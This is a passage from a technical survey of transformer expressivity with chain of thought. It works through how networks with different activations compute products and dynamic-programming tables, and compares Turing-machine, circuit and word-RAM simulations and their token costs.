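A ReLU layer can still multiply reasonably well over a limited range, and Akyürek and colleagues mention earlier work in which trained ReLU transformers used their non-linearities to multiply. But the DP theorem assumes that a network of one fixed size can approximate each component function to any accuracy and over any range, with weights that grow at most polynomially in the range and in 1/ε. A fixed-size ReLU network cannot do this for products.

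Adding layers is a much cheaper way to gain accuracy than adding width. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) proves that a ReLU network can approximate x² between 0 and 1 with a depth and size proportional to log(1/ε). The construction starts with a "tooth" function g, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying g to its own output doubles the number of teeth, so a few layers produce a very fine sawtooth. The approximation is

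x² ≈ x − g(x)/4 − g(g(x))/16 − …

Each further term doubles the number of segments and divides the largest error by four.

A shallow network cannot match this, because its number of segments grows only polynomially with its size (*Mathematical theory of deep learning*, 2024). By the bounds in *Deep neural network approximation theory for high-dimensional functions* (2021), a deep network can achieve an error of 0.001 with five layers and at most 92 parameters, and an error of 0.000001 with ten layers and at most 192 parameters.

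For products of numbers up to M, the depth and size are proportional to log(1/ε) + log M. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) also derives this bound from the one for squares. In the DP theorem, M can grow polynomially with the input length n. The ReLU network's depth would then grow with log n, but the theorem requires a fixed depth.

### Supplying squares as inputs

The DP proof uses squares even for edit distance, because attention needs them to find the position that holds a particular cell or letter. Some are squares of positions, which one can calculate in advance and include in the position encodings, so the network doesn't have to multiply to get them. Yang and colleagues describe encodings that contain both i and i² for this purpose.

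The squares of the cell indices are harder to obtain, because they depend on what the model has written in the chain. The theorem's set-up also has no embedding step that could add them. For edit distance, the network could write j² and k² into the chain alongside each cell. When k increases by 1, its square becomes k² + 2k + 1, which is a linear function of k² and k, so a ReLU network could update the squares without multiplying. Feng and colleagues use a similar trick in their proof for linear equations, where they obtain one square as a linear function of known quantities because multiplying would require a deeper network.

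### Gated units

Many current models use a gated unit called SwiGLU instead of a standard ReLU or GeLU layer. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that do. A gated unit computes two linear functions of its input, applies an activation function to one of them, and multiplies the results. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced SwiGLU, whose activation function is Swish(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x)), a smooth curve similar to GeLU. A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two, so the paper's experiments use two thirds of the usual hidden width to keep the number of parameters the same.

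Since multiplication is built in, two SwiGLU units can multiply any two numbers exactly:

ab = Swish(a)·b − Swish(−a)·b.

This works because Swish(a) − Swish(−a) = a for every a. For 3 × 2, Swish(3) is about 2.858 and Swish(−3) is about −0.142, so the result is (2.858 + 0.142) × 2 = 6. The inputs can be any size without scaling, and the only errors come from rounding.

A gated unit can also act as an ordinary one if the function without an activation is always 1. A SwiGLU layer can then approximate ReLU by scaling its inputs up, as a GeLU layer does. ReGLU, the gated unit that uses ReLU, can do everything in the following table exactly.

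| Operation | ReLU | GeLU | SwiGLU | ReGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | exact | exact | exact | exact |
| Minimum, selection, comparing whole numbers | exact | any accuracy, with larger weights | any accuracy, with larger weights | exact |
| Product of two varying numbers | accuracy limited by the layer's size | any accuracy, with larger weights; 3 or 4 units | exact; 2 units | exact; 2 units |

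In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024), Pan, Ganesh and colleagues adapted Feng and colleagues' lemmas to ReGLU. Their seven-layer transformer decides whether a logical formula can be true, using a chain of thought that tries values and backtracks when it meets a contradiction. When they built the network with the weights from their proof, it solved all the random test formulas correctly. But they found that even with exact arithmetic, errors in softmax attention prevent a network with fixed weights from handling larger formulas.

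### Which parts of the DP proof depend on the activation

Most of the feed-forward computation in the DP proof needs only ReLU. The network calculates the lengths of the input strings with a linear map. It uses comparisons to check whether it has reached the last cell. It uses selections to handle missing inputs and to choose between writing another cell and writing the final answer. For the three DP problems that Feng and colleagues check, ReLU can also compute the transition function and the order of the cells.

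The proof uses GeLU's curvature only to compute the squares that attention needs for its lookups. Gated units could compute these squares exactly, and a ReLU network could do without a squaring operation if it received the squares as inputs or updated them along the chain of thought.

The activation function matters more for DP problems whose transition functions contain products. A textbook example is finding the order for multiplying a series of matrices that takes the fewest scalar multiplications, where the number for each step is the product of three matrix dimensions. Fixed-size GeLU and gated layers can compute these products for inputs of any length, but fixed-size ReLU layers cannot. A ReLU transformer might still be able to solve the problem, because its attention layers also multiply numbers when they compare queries with keys.

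## The full construction: looking up earlier answers and filling the table

A feed-forward layer can compute a cell of the table only after attention has brought the right letters and earlier answers to the current position. Feng and colleagues use attention heads to look these up, and combine the lookups with the feed-forward calculations in a transformer that writes out the whole table.

### The COPY and MEAN operations

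The COPY operation uses an attention head to fetch a value from a single position. Position j matches position i if the dot product of i's query and j's key is close to zero. Each position also has a rank r, and COPY returns the value at the matching position with the highest rank. The head therefore fetches the latest match if the rank is the position number, and the earliest if the rank is minus the position number.

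Softmax attention cannot do this exactly, because it gives every visible position some weight. It can come as close as necessary if there is a clear gap between the target position and all the others. The lemma for COPY (C.7) requires two such gaps:

- Every dot product is either within ρ of zero (a match) or at most −δ (no match).
- The ranks of any two positions differ by at least δ.

If all the numbers involved lie between −M and M, and ρ is at most δ²/(8M), one attention head can perform COPY on n positions with error at most ε. Its weights are at most polynomial in M, 1/δ, log n and log(1/ε).

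In the proof, the head gives position j a score of λ times the dot product plus μ times the rank. With L = ln(2nM/ε), the proof sets λ = 8ML/δ² and μ = 3L/δ. λ is large enough that no rank can make up for a failed match, and μ is large enough to separate the best match from the other matches. Every wrong position then scores at least L below the target, so its weight is at most e^(−L) = ε/(2nM). The total weight on wrong positions is at most ε/(2M). Since two values differ by at most 2M, the output is off by at most ε.

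These weights are large mainly because of the ranks. For n = M = 1,000, δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, L is about 16.8, μ is about 50 and λ is about 134,000. If only one position can match, the head does not need ranks, and a λ of 17 is enough. This is true of lookups in a DP table, because each state appears only once in the chain.

The MEAN operation returns the average value over all matching positions. Its lemma (C.8) requires the matches to score even closer to zero, because any difference between their scores gives them unequal weights in the average. With the same numbers as before, ρ can be at most about 0.0000004, compared with 0.000125 for COPY.

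MEAN allows a network to count. If all queries and keys are zero, every earlier position matches, and the head can return the fraction of tokens of a certain kind. Multiplying this fraction by the number of positions gives the count. Feng and colleagues use this in their proof for arithmetic expressions, where the network has to count the equal signs it has written so far.

### Turning a squared distance into a dot product

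To find the position that holds a particular state, a head needs a score that is zero for that state and clearly negative for every other. Minus the squared distance between the target index a and the stored index b has this property:

−(a − b)² = −a² + 2ab − b².

The dot product of the query (a², a, 1) and the key (−1, 2b, −b²) is −(a − b)². If a and b are whole numbers, this score is 0 when they match and −1 or less otherwise, a gap of at least 1. For a state with two indices, the head adds up one such expression for each index.

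A head computes its queries and keys as linear functions of the vector at each position, so the feed-forward layers have to put the squares in that vector first. Yang and colleagues give a shorter version with the query (a, 1) and the key (2b, −b²). It leaves out −a², which would add the same amount to every score and so would not change the softmax weights. This version needs only the squares of stored indices, while Feng and colleagues' network also computes the squares of the targets.

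A gap of 1 is too small by itself. If a head attends to 1,000 positions and every wrong one scores exactly 1 below the target, the target gets only 0.3% of the weight. Multiplying all the scores by 14 widens the gap to at least 14, so each wrong position gets at most e^(−14), or about 0.00000083, of the target's weight, and the 999 wrong positions together get at most about 0.00083. Edit-distance answers for two 20-letter strings lie between 0 and 60, so the wrong positions change a fetched answer by at most 0.05, which rounding removes.

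Scoring by squared distance leaks less than this worst case. In a lookup by position number, only the target's two neighbours score 1 below it, the next two score 4 below, and the two after that score 9 below. With a scaling of 14, the total leakage is about 0.0000017, and adding more positions hardly changes it.

When only the gap is known, the scaling has to grow with the logarithm of the number of positions. Yang and colleagues work this out for copying a single bit, where an error of 1/4 is harmless. For n positions, a scaling of ln(8n) is enough, which is about 9 for 1,000 positions.

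### The theorem and its assumptions

Theorem 4.7, Feng and colleagues' main result on DP, provides a transformer of fixed size for each maximum input length n, with weights at most polynomial in n. It covers every DP problem that meets four assumptions:

- **Size (4.2).** The number of states is at most polynomial in the length of the input, and so are the input values, the stored answers and the final answer.
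- **Components (4.3).** A feed-forward network of fixed size with GeLU activation can approximate the function f that computes a state's answer, the functions g and h that pick out the input tokens and earlier states it needs, and the function u that turns the aggregated value into the final answer.
- **Order (4.4).** Such a network can also compute the next state from the current state and the lengths of the input strings.
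- **Aggregation (4.5).** Such a network can also decide whether a state's answer contributes to the final result.

As before, "approximate" means to reach any accuracy over any range with polynomial weights. The network must also keep small input errors from growing by more than a constant factor.

Feng and colleagues call these assumptions mild, and they hold for many textbook problems, but each excludes some cases. The size assumption excludes the standard DP algorithm for finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities (the travelling salesman problem). It has a state for each combination of a set of visited cities and a current city, or about 21 million states for 20 cities, and each additional city roughly doubles the number.

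### Tracing one step through the four blocks

The proof builds the transformer from four blocks, each made of one or more layers. The vector at each position has separate slots for an input letter, a state, that state's answer, the final answer, a separator and the position number. Slots that do not apply contain zeros. Each layer uses the residual connections to write its results into unused slots and leave the others unchanged. Yang and colleagues compare a transformer built this way to a simple program that sets each of its variables once.

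The proof assumes that no state's vector is all zeros, because an all-zero vector represents an empty slot. For edit distance, cell (0, 0) would break this assumption, but storing each cell (j, k) as (j, k, 1) fixes the problem.

The step that produces cell (2, 1) in the earlier example shows what each block does. The task was to turn "ab" into "b". The letters and the two vertical bars take up positions 1 to 5, and cells (0, 0) to (2, 0) take up positions 6 to 10. The network runs at position 10, which holds cell (2, 0) and its answer, 4.

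**Block 1 finds the problem size and the next state.** One head per separator uses COPY to fetch that separator's position. The separators are at positions 3 and 5, so the strings have lengths 3 − 1 = 2 and 5 − 3 − 1 = 1. A feed-forward network then computes the next state. The current column, 0, is less than the second string's length, so the network stays in the same row and moves to (2, 1).

**Block 2 works out which letters and earlier states the next state depends on.** It uses no attention. The function g gives the positions of the two letters, 2 and 4. The function h gives the three earlier states: (2, 0) to the left, (1, 1) above and (1, 0) on the diagonal. The block also computes the squares for the lookups and sets two flags, which record whether the current state is the last one and whether its answer counts towards the final result. Both flags are off at position 10.

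**Block 3 fetches the inputs and applies the transition function.** It has one head for each item, so edit distance needs five. Two heads find the letters by position number, and both return "b". The other three find the earlier answers by comparing states. Their squared distances are:

| Stored cell | Stored answer | Distance² from (2, 0) | Distance² from (1, 1) | Distance² from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
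| (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Each target is at distance 0 from exactly one stored cell, so the heads return 4, 3 and 2. With a scaling of 14, the last value is about 2.0000008, because three wrong cells at distance 1 still get a small weight in the average. The letters match, so the replacement cost is 0, and the feed-forward layers compute min(4 + 2, 3 + 2, 2 + 0) = min(6, 5, 2) = 2.

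**Block 4 continues the chain or finishes it.** Since (2, 0) is not the last state, the network outputs the next state and its answer, (2, 1) and 2. Rounding removes the small errors, and the result becomes position 11. On the next pass, the last-state flag is on, so the network aggregates instead of outputting another state. For edit distance, the final answer is the value of the last cell, so a COPY fetches that value and the network outputs 2.

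By induction, the whole table is correct, because rounding makes each new cell exactly right whenever all the earlier ones are.

Other problems require more computation in block 4. To find a maximum, one head performs a COPY over the relevant states, using their stored answers as ranks. Equal answers violate the lemma's requirement that ranks differ, but the head still returns the maximum because it averages over the tied positions, which all hold the same answer.

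To compute a sum, one attention head finds the mean of the answers to be summed, and another finds the fraction of positions that hold those answers. Multiplying the fraction by the number of positions and then by the mean gives the sum. For DP problems that end in a sum, the proof uses GeLU's curvature to compute these products of varying numbers, as it does to compute the squares. A ReLU network could avoid the products by keeping a running total in the chain.

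The written proof contains two small errors that do not affect the theorem. First, it does not explain how the chain begins, because the rule for the next state needs a current state and the final bar of the input has none. A selection that outputs (0, 0) at that bar would fix this. Second, Block 4 chooses its output using the flag for answers that count, when it should use the last-state flag. For the longest increasing subsequence, the flag for answers that count is already on at the first cell, so the network would output its final answer after a single step.

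### Why each state may depend on only a few others

Block 3 uses one head for each letter and each earlier answer, and a feed-forward network of fixed size has to combine them. This is why the transition function may use only a constant number of each. The usual method for the longest increasing subsequence breaks this rule. It computes

dp(j) = 1 + the largest dp(k) over all k < j with s(k) < s(j),

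where s(j) is the j-th number in the list, and the largest value counts as 0 if there is no such k.

The version with two indices spreads this search over many states, with k as the latest position allowed for the second-last element. Its transition function is

dp(j, 0) = 1, and dp(j, k) = max( dp(j, k−1), dp(k, k−1) × t + 1 ) for k > 0,

where t is 1 if s(j) > s(k) and 0 otherwise. Each state now needs two numbers from the list and two earlier answers. The first of these answers is the best result so far, and the second is the finished result for position k. For the list 2, 5, 3, the table is:

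| State | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | start | 1 |
| (2, 0) | start | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 5 > 2, so max(1, 1 + 1) | 2 |
| (3, 0) | start | 1 |
| (3, 1) | 3 > 2, so max(1, 1 + 1) | 2 |
| (3, 2) | 3 < 5, so max(2, 0 + 1) | 2 |

The final answer is the largest of dp(1, 0), dp(2, 1) and dp(3, 2), which is 2. For a list of 100 numbers, 100 of the 5,050 states are starting states, and the other 4,950 correspond to the comparisons the usual method makes inside its 100 steps. The rewriting therefore adds hardly any computation but makes the chain of thought about 50 times longer.

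The same trick works whenever a transition takes a maximum, minimum or sum over many earlier answers, because the algorithm can process them one at a time. In ordering matrix multiplications, for example, each answer is a minimum over all the places to split the sequence of matrices. Adding a third index for the split makes the table grow with the cube of the sequence's length instead of the square.

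This rewriting isn't always necessary, because a COPY head can itself find a maximum over many positions. Suppose the list contains only 150 different values, as in Feng and colleagues' experiments. The key at position k can mark the value s(k) with a 1 in one of 150 places. The query at position j can have −1 in the places for values of s(j) or more, and 0 elsewhere. The dot product is then 0 if s(k) < s(j) and −1 otherwise. With dp(k) as the rank, a single head finds the largest earlier answer that the usual method needs. The query must be as wide as the number of different values, so this doesn't work at a fixed width if that number grows with the list. But it may help explain why the models in those experiments easily learned the shorter, one-index version, which the theorem doesn't cover.

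### Grammar parsing and lookups that depend on the input

Membership testing for context-free grammars needs more indices. Feng and colleagues first rewrite the grammar so that every rule turns a symbol into either nothing or exactly two symbols. Each state has six indices, (t, i, j, k, A, r). Its answer is yes if symbol A can generate the stretch of the string from letter i + 1 to letter j, using one of the first r rules and splitting the stretch at k or earlier. The index t counts passes over the table. Repeated passes are necessary because, when a symbol can turn into nothing, one symbol's answer can depend on another's for the same stretch.

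As in the longest increasing subsequence, the indices k and r break the search over all splits and rules into small steps. A state's answer is yes if it was already yes with one rule fewer. It is also yes if rule r turns A into B and C, B can generate the part before the split, and C can generate the part after it. Each answer depends on at most three earlier ones, but the table is very large. For a string of 20 letters and a grammar with 10 rules for expanding 5 symbols, it has 584,430 states, compared with 441 for the edit distance between two strings of that length.

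The theorem allows the function h, which picks out earlier states, to use only the current state and the input lengths. But when the grammar is part of the input, the choice of states also depends on B and C, which the network has to read from the input. Feng and colleagues therefore add a layer, so that one layer fetches B and C and the next uses them to look up the earlier answers. If the grammar is fixed, a lookup table in a feed-forward layer can supply B and C instead.

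The extra layer makes the method useful for more problems than the theorem's formula appears to cover. The knapsack problem, for example, is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. If an item weighs 7, the transition function has to look up the best result for a limit 7 lower. The state to look up depends on the item's weight, so the network must first fetch that weight from the input.

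### Vectors instead of words

The chain in the theorem consists of rounded vectors, not tokens from a fixed vocabulary. An ordinary output layer could do the rounding if the vocabulary had a token for every valid value. For a network output x, it could score the token for each number t as 2tx − t², which is highest for the t nearest to x. Feng and colleagues use a related output layer in their proof for linear equations, where the vocabulary must include a name for every variable.

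Such a vocabulary would have to grow roughly with the cube of the string length. For two 20-letter strings, 441 cells and 61 possible costs make 26,901 combinations, which is still fewer than the number of tokens in some real vocabularies.

With a fixed vocabulary, the model has to spell out large numbers digit by digit. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* that the number of tokens needed to write a number is then at least proportional to its number of bits. Each table entry has a number of bits proportional to log n, so this alone lengthens the chain by a factor of about log n.

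Spelling out numbers also makes the network harder to construct. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed width can run textbook algorithms with little overhead if the elements of its chain are vectors. To do the same with ordinary tokens, their constructions need either a width that grows with the square of log n or an additional recurrent layer, which updates a running memory from one token to the next. These results suggest that vectors matter to the DP theorem, but they don't prove that a standard transformer of fixed width needs them, and slower simulations with ordinary tokens exist.

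In Feng and colleagues' construction for arithmetic modulo a prime, a transformer with five layers and five heads per layer can write out the evaluation of an expression in ordinary mathematical notation and does not need vectors.

### Weights that depend on the input length

The theorem lets the weights depend on the maximum length n. Yang and colleagues warn that this dependence needs limits, because without them a construction could decide problems that no computer can solve. They recommend stating how hard it is to compute the weights for a given length. For edit distance and the longest increasing subsequence, the weights are easy to compute, because the proofs give explicit formulas for scaling factors such as λ and μ. The general theorem only assumes that suitable weights exist for the component functions, so it does not limit how hard they are to compute.

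Later constructions avoid the dependence on n. In the two fixed-width constructions of Li and colleagues, the weights are the same for all input lengths, and only the precision grows. They use hard attention, which picks out the highest score however small the gap. They represent each number as a direction, which leaves a guaranteed gap of only about 2.5 × 10^(−13) for indices up to 1,000. Softmax attention would have to multiply such scores by tens of trillions. Yang and colleagues describe another solution, which works with softmax attention and squared distances. It adds higher powers of the position, such as i³, to the position encodings, so that the gaps between scores grow with the input.

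Large weights are not essential either. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) constructs a transformer that can simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a general computer, using weights that take only three values. It uses successive layers to run a binary search for the latest symbol written at a given place. Its depth and width therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, whereas the DP theorem keeps both fixed and lets the weights grow.

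### Transition functions that a small network can compute

The assumption about components also excludes some very simple functions, such as deciding whether a whole number up to n is odd. The output would have to switch between 0 and 1 about n times as the number increases. As with squaring, the output of a fixed-size ReLU network has too few straight segments to do this for large n. The output of a fixed-size GeLU network can also change direction only a limited number of times, however large its weights are.

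A DP algorithm can often get around this by storing more information in its answers. For example, if the number goes up by 1 at each step, the chain can include a bit that the network flips every time. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on both the problem and how the algorithm is written. The construction spreads the work over the chain, but someone still has to find a version of the algorithm whose steps are all simple enough.

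### Why log precision is enough

Rounding errors grow by at most a polynomial factor in n as they pass through the network, because the weights are polynomial in n and the number of layers is fixed. Feng and colleagues show this by bounding the effect of each operation. Softmax does not magnify errors, GeLU magnifies them by a factor of at most 2, and a linear map magnifies them by an amount that depends on its weights. A large enough multiple of log n bits of precision can therefore offset the growth.

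This multiple can be large in the worst case. If each of ten layers magnified errors by up to n³, the total factor could reach n³⁰. For n = 1,000, keeping the final error below 1/n would then take about 310 bits after the binary point. Actual errors would usually grow much less, but the theorem does not show that 16 or 32 bits are enough at any particular length.

The squares in the lookups are the most obvious problem for real hardware. The standard 32-bit format represents every whole number exactly up to 4,096², but bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, does so only up to 16². Beyond these limits, rounding errors can be as large as the gap of 1 between the target position and its neighbours. A network could avoid this by splitting each index into digits and matching them separately, but it would need more numbers per position as the input grows.

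## Proofs by simulating general computers, and how many steps they need

The DP theorem covers an algorithm only if small feed-forward networks can compute each of its parts. Another kind of proof avoids this condition by showing that a transformer with chain of thought can run any computer program, including any DP algorithm. The number of tokens the transformer needs depends on which kind of computer it simulates, because the same algorithm can take far more steps on one than on another.

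### Rebuilding a tape from written moves

The usual choice is a Turing machine, which has a finite set of internal states and one or more tapes. Each tape is a row of cells that hold one symbol each, and has a head that sits over one cell. The machine's state and the symbols under its heads determine its next state, the symbols it writes and the direction in which each head moves.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, simulate each step of a Turing machine with one token that records the new state, the symbols written and the head moves. Each machine has only finitely many possible records, so a fixed vocabulary is enough, whereas the DP theorem needs vectors.

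The chain never shows the tape itself, so the transformer has to work out which symbol is under a head. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the method in three steps. The network adds up the head's moves to get its current position, finds the most recent step at which the head was there, and reads off the symbol written at that step. For example:

| Step | Head position | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
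| 1 | 0 | a | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | b | +1 |
| 3 | 2 | c | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | d | +1 |
| 5 | 2 | e | −1 |

The moves add up to 1, so at step 6 the head is over cell 1. It was last there at step 4, when the machine wrote d over the earlier b, so it now reads d.

Attention computes averages, not sums. At token i, a head that attends evenly to all earlier tokens gets the sum of the moves divided by i. Cell 3 therefore appears as 3/10 at token 10 but as 3/7 at token 7, and a direct comparison would miss the match. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, which subtracts the average from a list of numbers and rescales the list to a fixed length. Another head computes 1/i by attending evenly to all tokens, with a value of 1 at the start token and 0 elsewhere. If h is the head's position on the tape, the network then normalises the vector

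(h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i).

The average is already zero, and rescaling removes the common factor 1/i, leaving a direction that depends only on h. The dot product of two such directions is 1 if the positions are equal and less than 1 otherwise. An extra term in the score favours later tokens, so the head attends to the latest match.

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses averaging hard attention, log precision and two less common features. One is strict masking, which lets a token attend to earlier tokens but not to itself. Without it, each token's best match would be itself. The other is projected pre-norm, which applies a linear map before normalising, so a layer can pick out the few numbers it needs and normalise only those. Standard models normalise the whole vector that enters each part of a layer.

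### What different numbers of steps allow

The simulation shows that a transformer can do in t tokens whatever a Turing machine can do in t steps. Merrill and Sabharwal also prove two limits in the other direction, which hold with or without the unusual features:

- **Time.** A Turing machine can reproduce everything a transformer does while writing t tokens in about (n + t)² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. There are n + t passes, and each attends to at most n + t positions.
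- **Memory.** The machine only has to store the t tokens, plus working space proportional to the logarithm of n + t, because it can recompute each pass from scratch.

Together, these results give different limits for different lengths of chain:

| Length of chain | What it is enough for | What it cannot go beyond |
|---|---|---|
| proportional to log n | no known problem that needs it | memory proportional to log n |
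| proportional to n | any finite automaton, and any algorithm that takes linear time on a Turing machine | memory proportional to n, and roughly n² time |
| polynomial in n | every problem in P | P |

The last row is an exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe it is the first such match. The result covers every DP algorithm with a polynomial-size table and a transition function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. These functions include some that the DP theorem excludes, such as testing whether a large whole number is odd. The result does not cover the standard algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, because its table is exponentially large.

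A chain of linear length is enough for the automata behind the impossibility theorems, which need only n + 1 steps, but it is unlikely to be enough for every context-free grammar. If it were, the time limit would imply that membership can be tested in roughly n² steps, but the fastest method Merrill and Sabharwal cite takes about as long as multiplying two n-by-n matrices.

Logarithmic chains add even less than the table suggests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove that with log precision and a fixed number of binary places, a transformer that writes about log n tokens stays inside TC0. For an input of 1,000 letters, log n is about ten, and a chain of ten binary tokens has only 1,024 possible versions. A circuit can check them all in parallel, find the one whose every token matches what the transformer would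 write, and output its answer. This makes the circuit about 1,000 times larger but only slightly deeper. The method fails for chains of n tokens because they have at least 2ⁿ possible versions.

### One token per gate

Li, Liu and colleagues also prove that a fixed-depth transformer can evaluate any circuit of T gates with a chain of about T tokens, for any T polynomial in n. The transformer's width grows with log n, and each number needs only a constant number of bits.

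Suppose each gate in a circuit has a higher number than its inputs. The encoding at each position holds the type of the next gate and the numbers of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, a feed-forward layer computes the gate's output, and that bit becomes the next token. For the circuit (NOT x₁) AND x₂ and the input 01, the chain has two tokens, first NOT 0 = 1 and then 1 AND 1 = 1.

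A DP table can be turned into a circuit by making each cell a block of gates. For edit distance, the block for cell (j, k) receives two letters and three earlier answers in binary. Its gates compare the letters, add the costs and select the smallest total. The number of gates in a block is proportional to the number of binary digits in an answer, so an n-by-n table needs about n² log n gates and as many tokens. For two 20-letter strings, the answers have at most six binary digits and each block has on the order of 100 gates, so the 441 cells would take tens of thousands of tokens.

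Edit distance suits this method because the wiring depends only on j and k. In the knapsack problem, the cell to look up also depends on an item's weight. A circuit's wires are fixed, so it needs extra gates to select the right cell from all the candidates, which makes the chain of thought longer.

The proof uses a separate circuit for each input length and stores that circuit in the position encodings. The number of parameters therefore grows with the number of gates, and the weights for different lengths can be unrelated. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation instead uses the same weights at every length.

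Part of the circuit result needs no unproved assumption. With a constant number of bits per number, a single pass stays inside AC0, which provably cannot compute parity. Chain of thought definitely adds power in this setting, because a chain of linear length is enough to compute parity.

A wider network can compute more per token. With width polynomial in n and logarithmic precision, each new token can be any TC0 function of the earlier ones, instead of the output of a single gate. The usual one-index method for the longest increasing subsequence would then need only one token for each binary digit of each answer, or about n log n tokens. TC0 circuits can find the maximum of many earlier answers at once, so the search need not be spread over a larger table.

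Li, Liu and colleagues tested whether chain of thought helps only because it supplies more training labels. For comparison, they trained some models to predict the same intermediate results at the input positions, without writing them out and reading them back. On three tasks that researchers believe to be serial, including composing shuffles of five objects, models with chain of thought always did better. The difference was largest for shallow models.

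### Softmax attention and low precision

Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation relies on hard attention. Softmax attention would need very large weights to distinguish numbers that the network stores as directions. Moritz Brösamle and Stephan Eckstein avoid this in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* by representing positions in binary. Every number in the network is then −1, 0 or 1 before the conversion to softmax, and there are clear gaps between the attention scores, so the computation still works when the activations and attention weights are rounded.

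The cost, as mentioned earlier, is that depth and width grow with the logarithm of the number of machine steps. Doubling the length of both strings in an edit-distance problem quadruples the number of steps, which adds a fixed number of layers. Brösamle and Eckstein compare their construction with earlier ones, where t is the number of machine steps:

| Construction | Attention | Depth | Width | Bits per number | Tokens |
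|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | hard | fixed | fixed | log t | t |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | softmax | fixed | log t | fixed | t log t |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | fixed | fixed | t | exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax | log t | log t | log log t | t |

The entries are growth rates without constant factors. Jiang and colleagues' construction keeps all its weights fixed, but it needs exponentially many tokens, which makes it useless for filling in a dynamic programming table.

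Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that rounding to bfloat16 is safe in their construction for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. Similar rounding can break the earlier log-precision constructions at short contexts, even with 32 bits. But Brösamle and Eckstein's construction has logarithmic depth, so it does not show that a fixed-depth network could work with so few bits. Logarithmic depth is powerful even without chain of thought, and the same paper describes a transformer that uses this depth to run any finite automaton by combining neighbouring stretches of the string in a binary tree.

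The paper also analyses a "summarised" chain of thought, in which the model writes a segment of reasoning, ends it with a summary, and continues from the summary alone. The length of the context then depends on how much memory the computation needs, not on how long it runs. In edit distance, each row of the table depends only on the row before it, so the context needs to hold only about n entries at a time, although the model still has to generate all n².

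Brösamle and Eckstein tested the idea on Sudoku puzzles by training small transformers to imitate a search that tries values and backtracks. With summaries, the models reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size with an ordinary chain of thought failed beyond a certain context length. Making these models larger helped, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This fits the new theory better than the log-precision theory, which suggests that longer contexts need more bits.

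### Random access to memory

A Turing machine's head moves one cell at a time, so if a DP algorithm needs an entry from a distant part of the table, the machine may have to scan much of its tape to reach it. In the worst case, t steps on an ordinary computer become about t² steps on a Turing machine. An algorithm that fills an n-by-n table in n² steps could then need n⁴ tokens.

Edit distance avoids this penalty because each row uses the answers of the previous row in the order the machine wrote them. A Turing machine can keep the previous row on one tape, write the new row on another, and rewind both at the end of each row. It can also store each answer as its difference from a neighbouring one. This difference is always between −2 and 2, because one insertion or deletion turns either subproblem into the other. Each cell then takes a fixed number of steps, and the machine adds up the differences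 at the end. The calculation takes about n² tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

Li, Svete and colleagues give a more efficient method for algorithms that jump around in memory in their 2026 work on representing algorithms. They simulate a word RAM, a model of an ordinary computer that can read or write any memory cell in one step. Each cell holds a word of w bits, where w is proportional to the logarithm of n + t, so a word can hold any address.

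In the version with ordinary tokens, every write to memory appears in the chain as an address followed by a value, both in binary. The network reads a cell by using attention to find the latest entry with the right address and fetch its value. This resembles the Turing-machine method, except that the chain contains each address, so the network doesn't have to work it out by adding up head moves.

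Simple instructions such as additions and comparisons take a number of tokens proportional to w. Multiplication and division take up to w², because the transformer cannot do them in a single pass and has to break them into smaller steps. Filling an edit-distance table therefore takes about n² log n tokens. Finding the best order for multiplying n matrices takes about n³ log² n, since the textbook algorithm has n³ steps and multiplies numbers.

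Ordinary tokens have to spell out each w-bit word, so any simulation that writes a new word at each of t steps needs about t × w tokens. The method achieves this if the program does not multiply or divide. A particular problem can sometimes be solved with fewer tokens by not writing out full words. The edit-distance calculation with small differences does this, since it never writes out the full answers.

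In this version, the network's width grows with the input. A network of fixed width cannot hold all w bits of a word side by side, so it represents the number as a direction, as Merrill and Sabharwal do. To write the number out, the network repeatedly halves it and outputs the remainder as a bit. The next pass needs the halved number, but an ordinary token carries only the bit. Reading a number back from its bits causes a similar problem.

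Either of two extensions solves both problems. In continuous chain of thought, the model passes a short vector to the next step along with each token. In a hybrid model, a recurrent layer at the bottom of the network carries the number forward. It is still not known whether a standard fixed-width transformer can simulate a word RAM this efficiently.

For an n-by-n table, the methods compare as follows. The last column omits constant factors, which can be large, and uses base-2 logarithms.

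| Method | Length of chain | For n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct DP construction, with vectors | n² | 1 million |
| Turing machine, edit distance | n² | 1 million |
| Turing machine, worst case | n⁴ | 1 trillion |
| Circuit, edit distance | n² log n | 10 million |
| Word RAM, additions and comparisons only | n² log n | 10 million |
| Word RAM, with multiplication | n² log² n | 100 million |

### Lower bounds on the length of a chain

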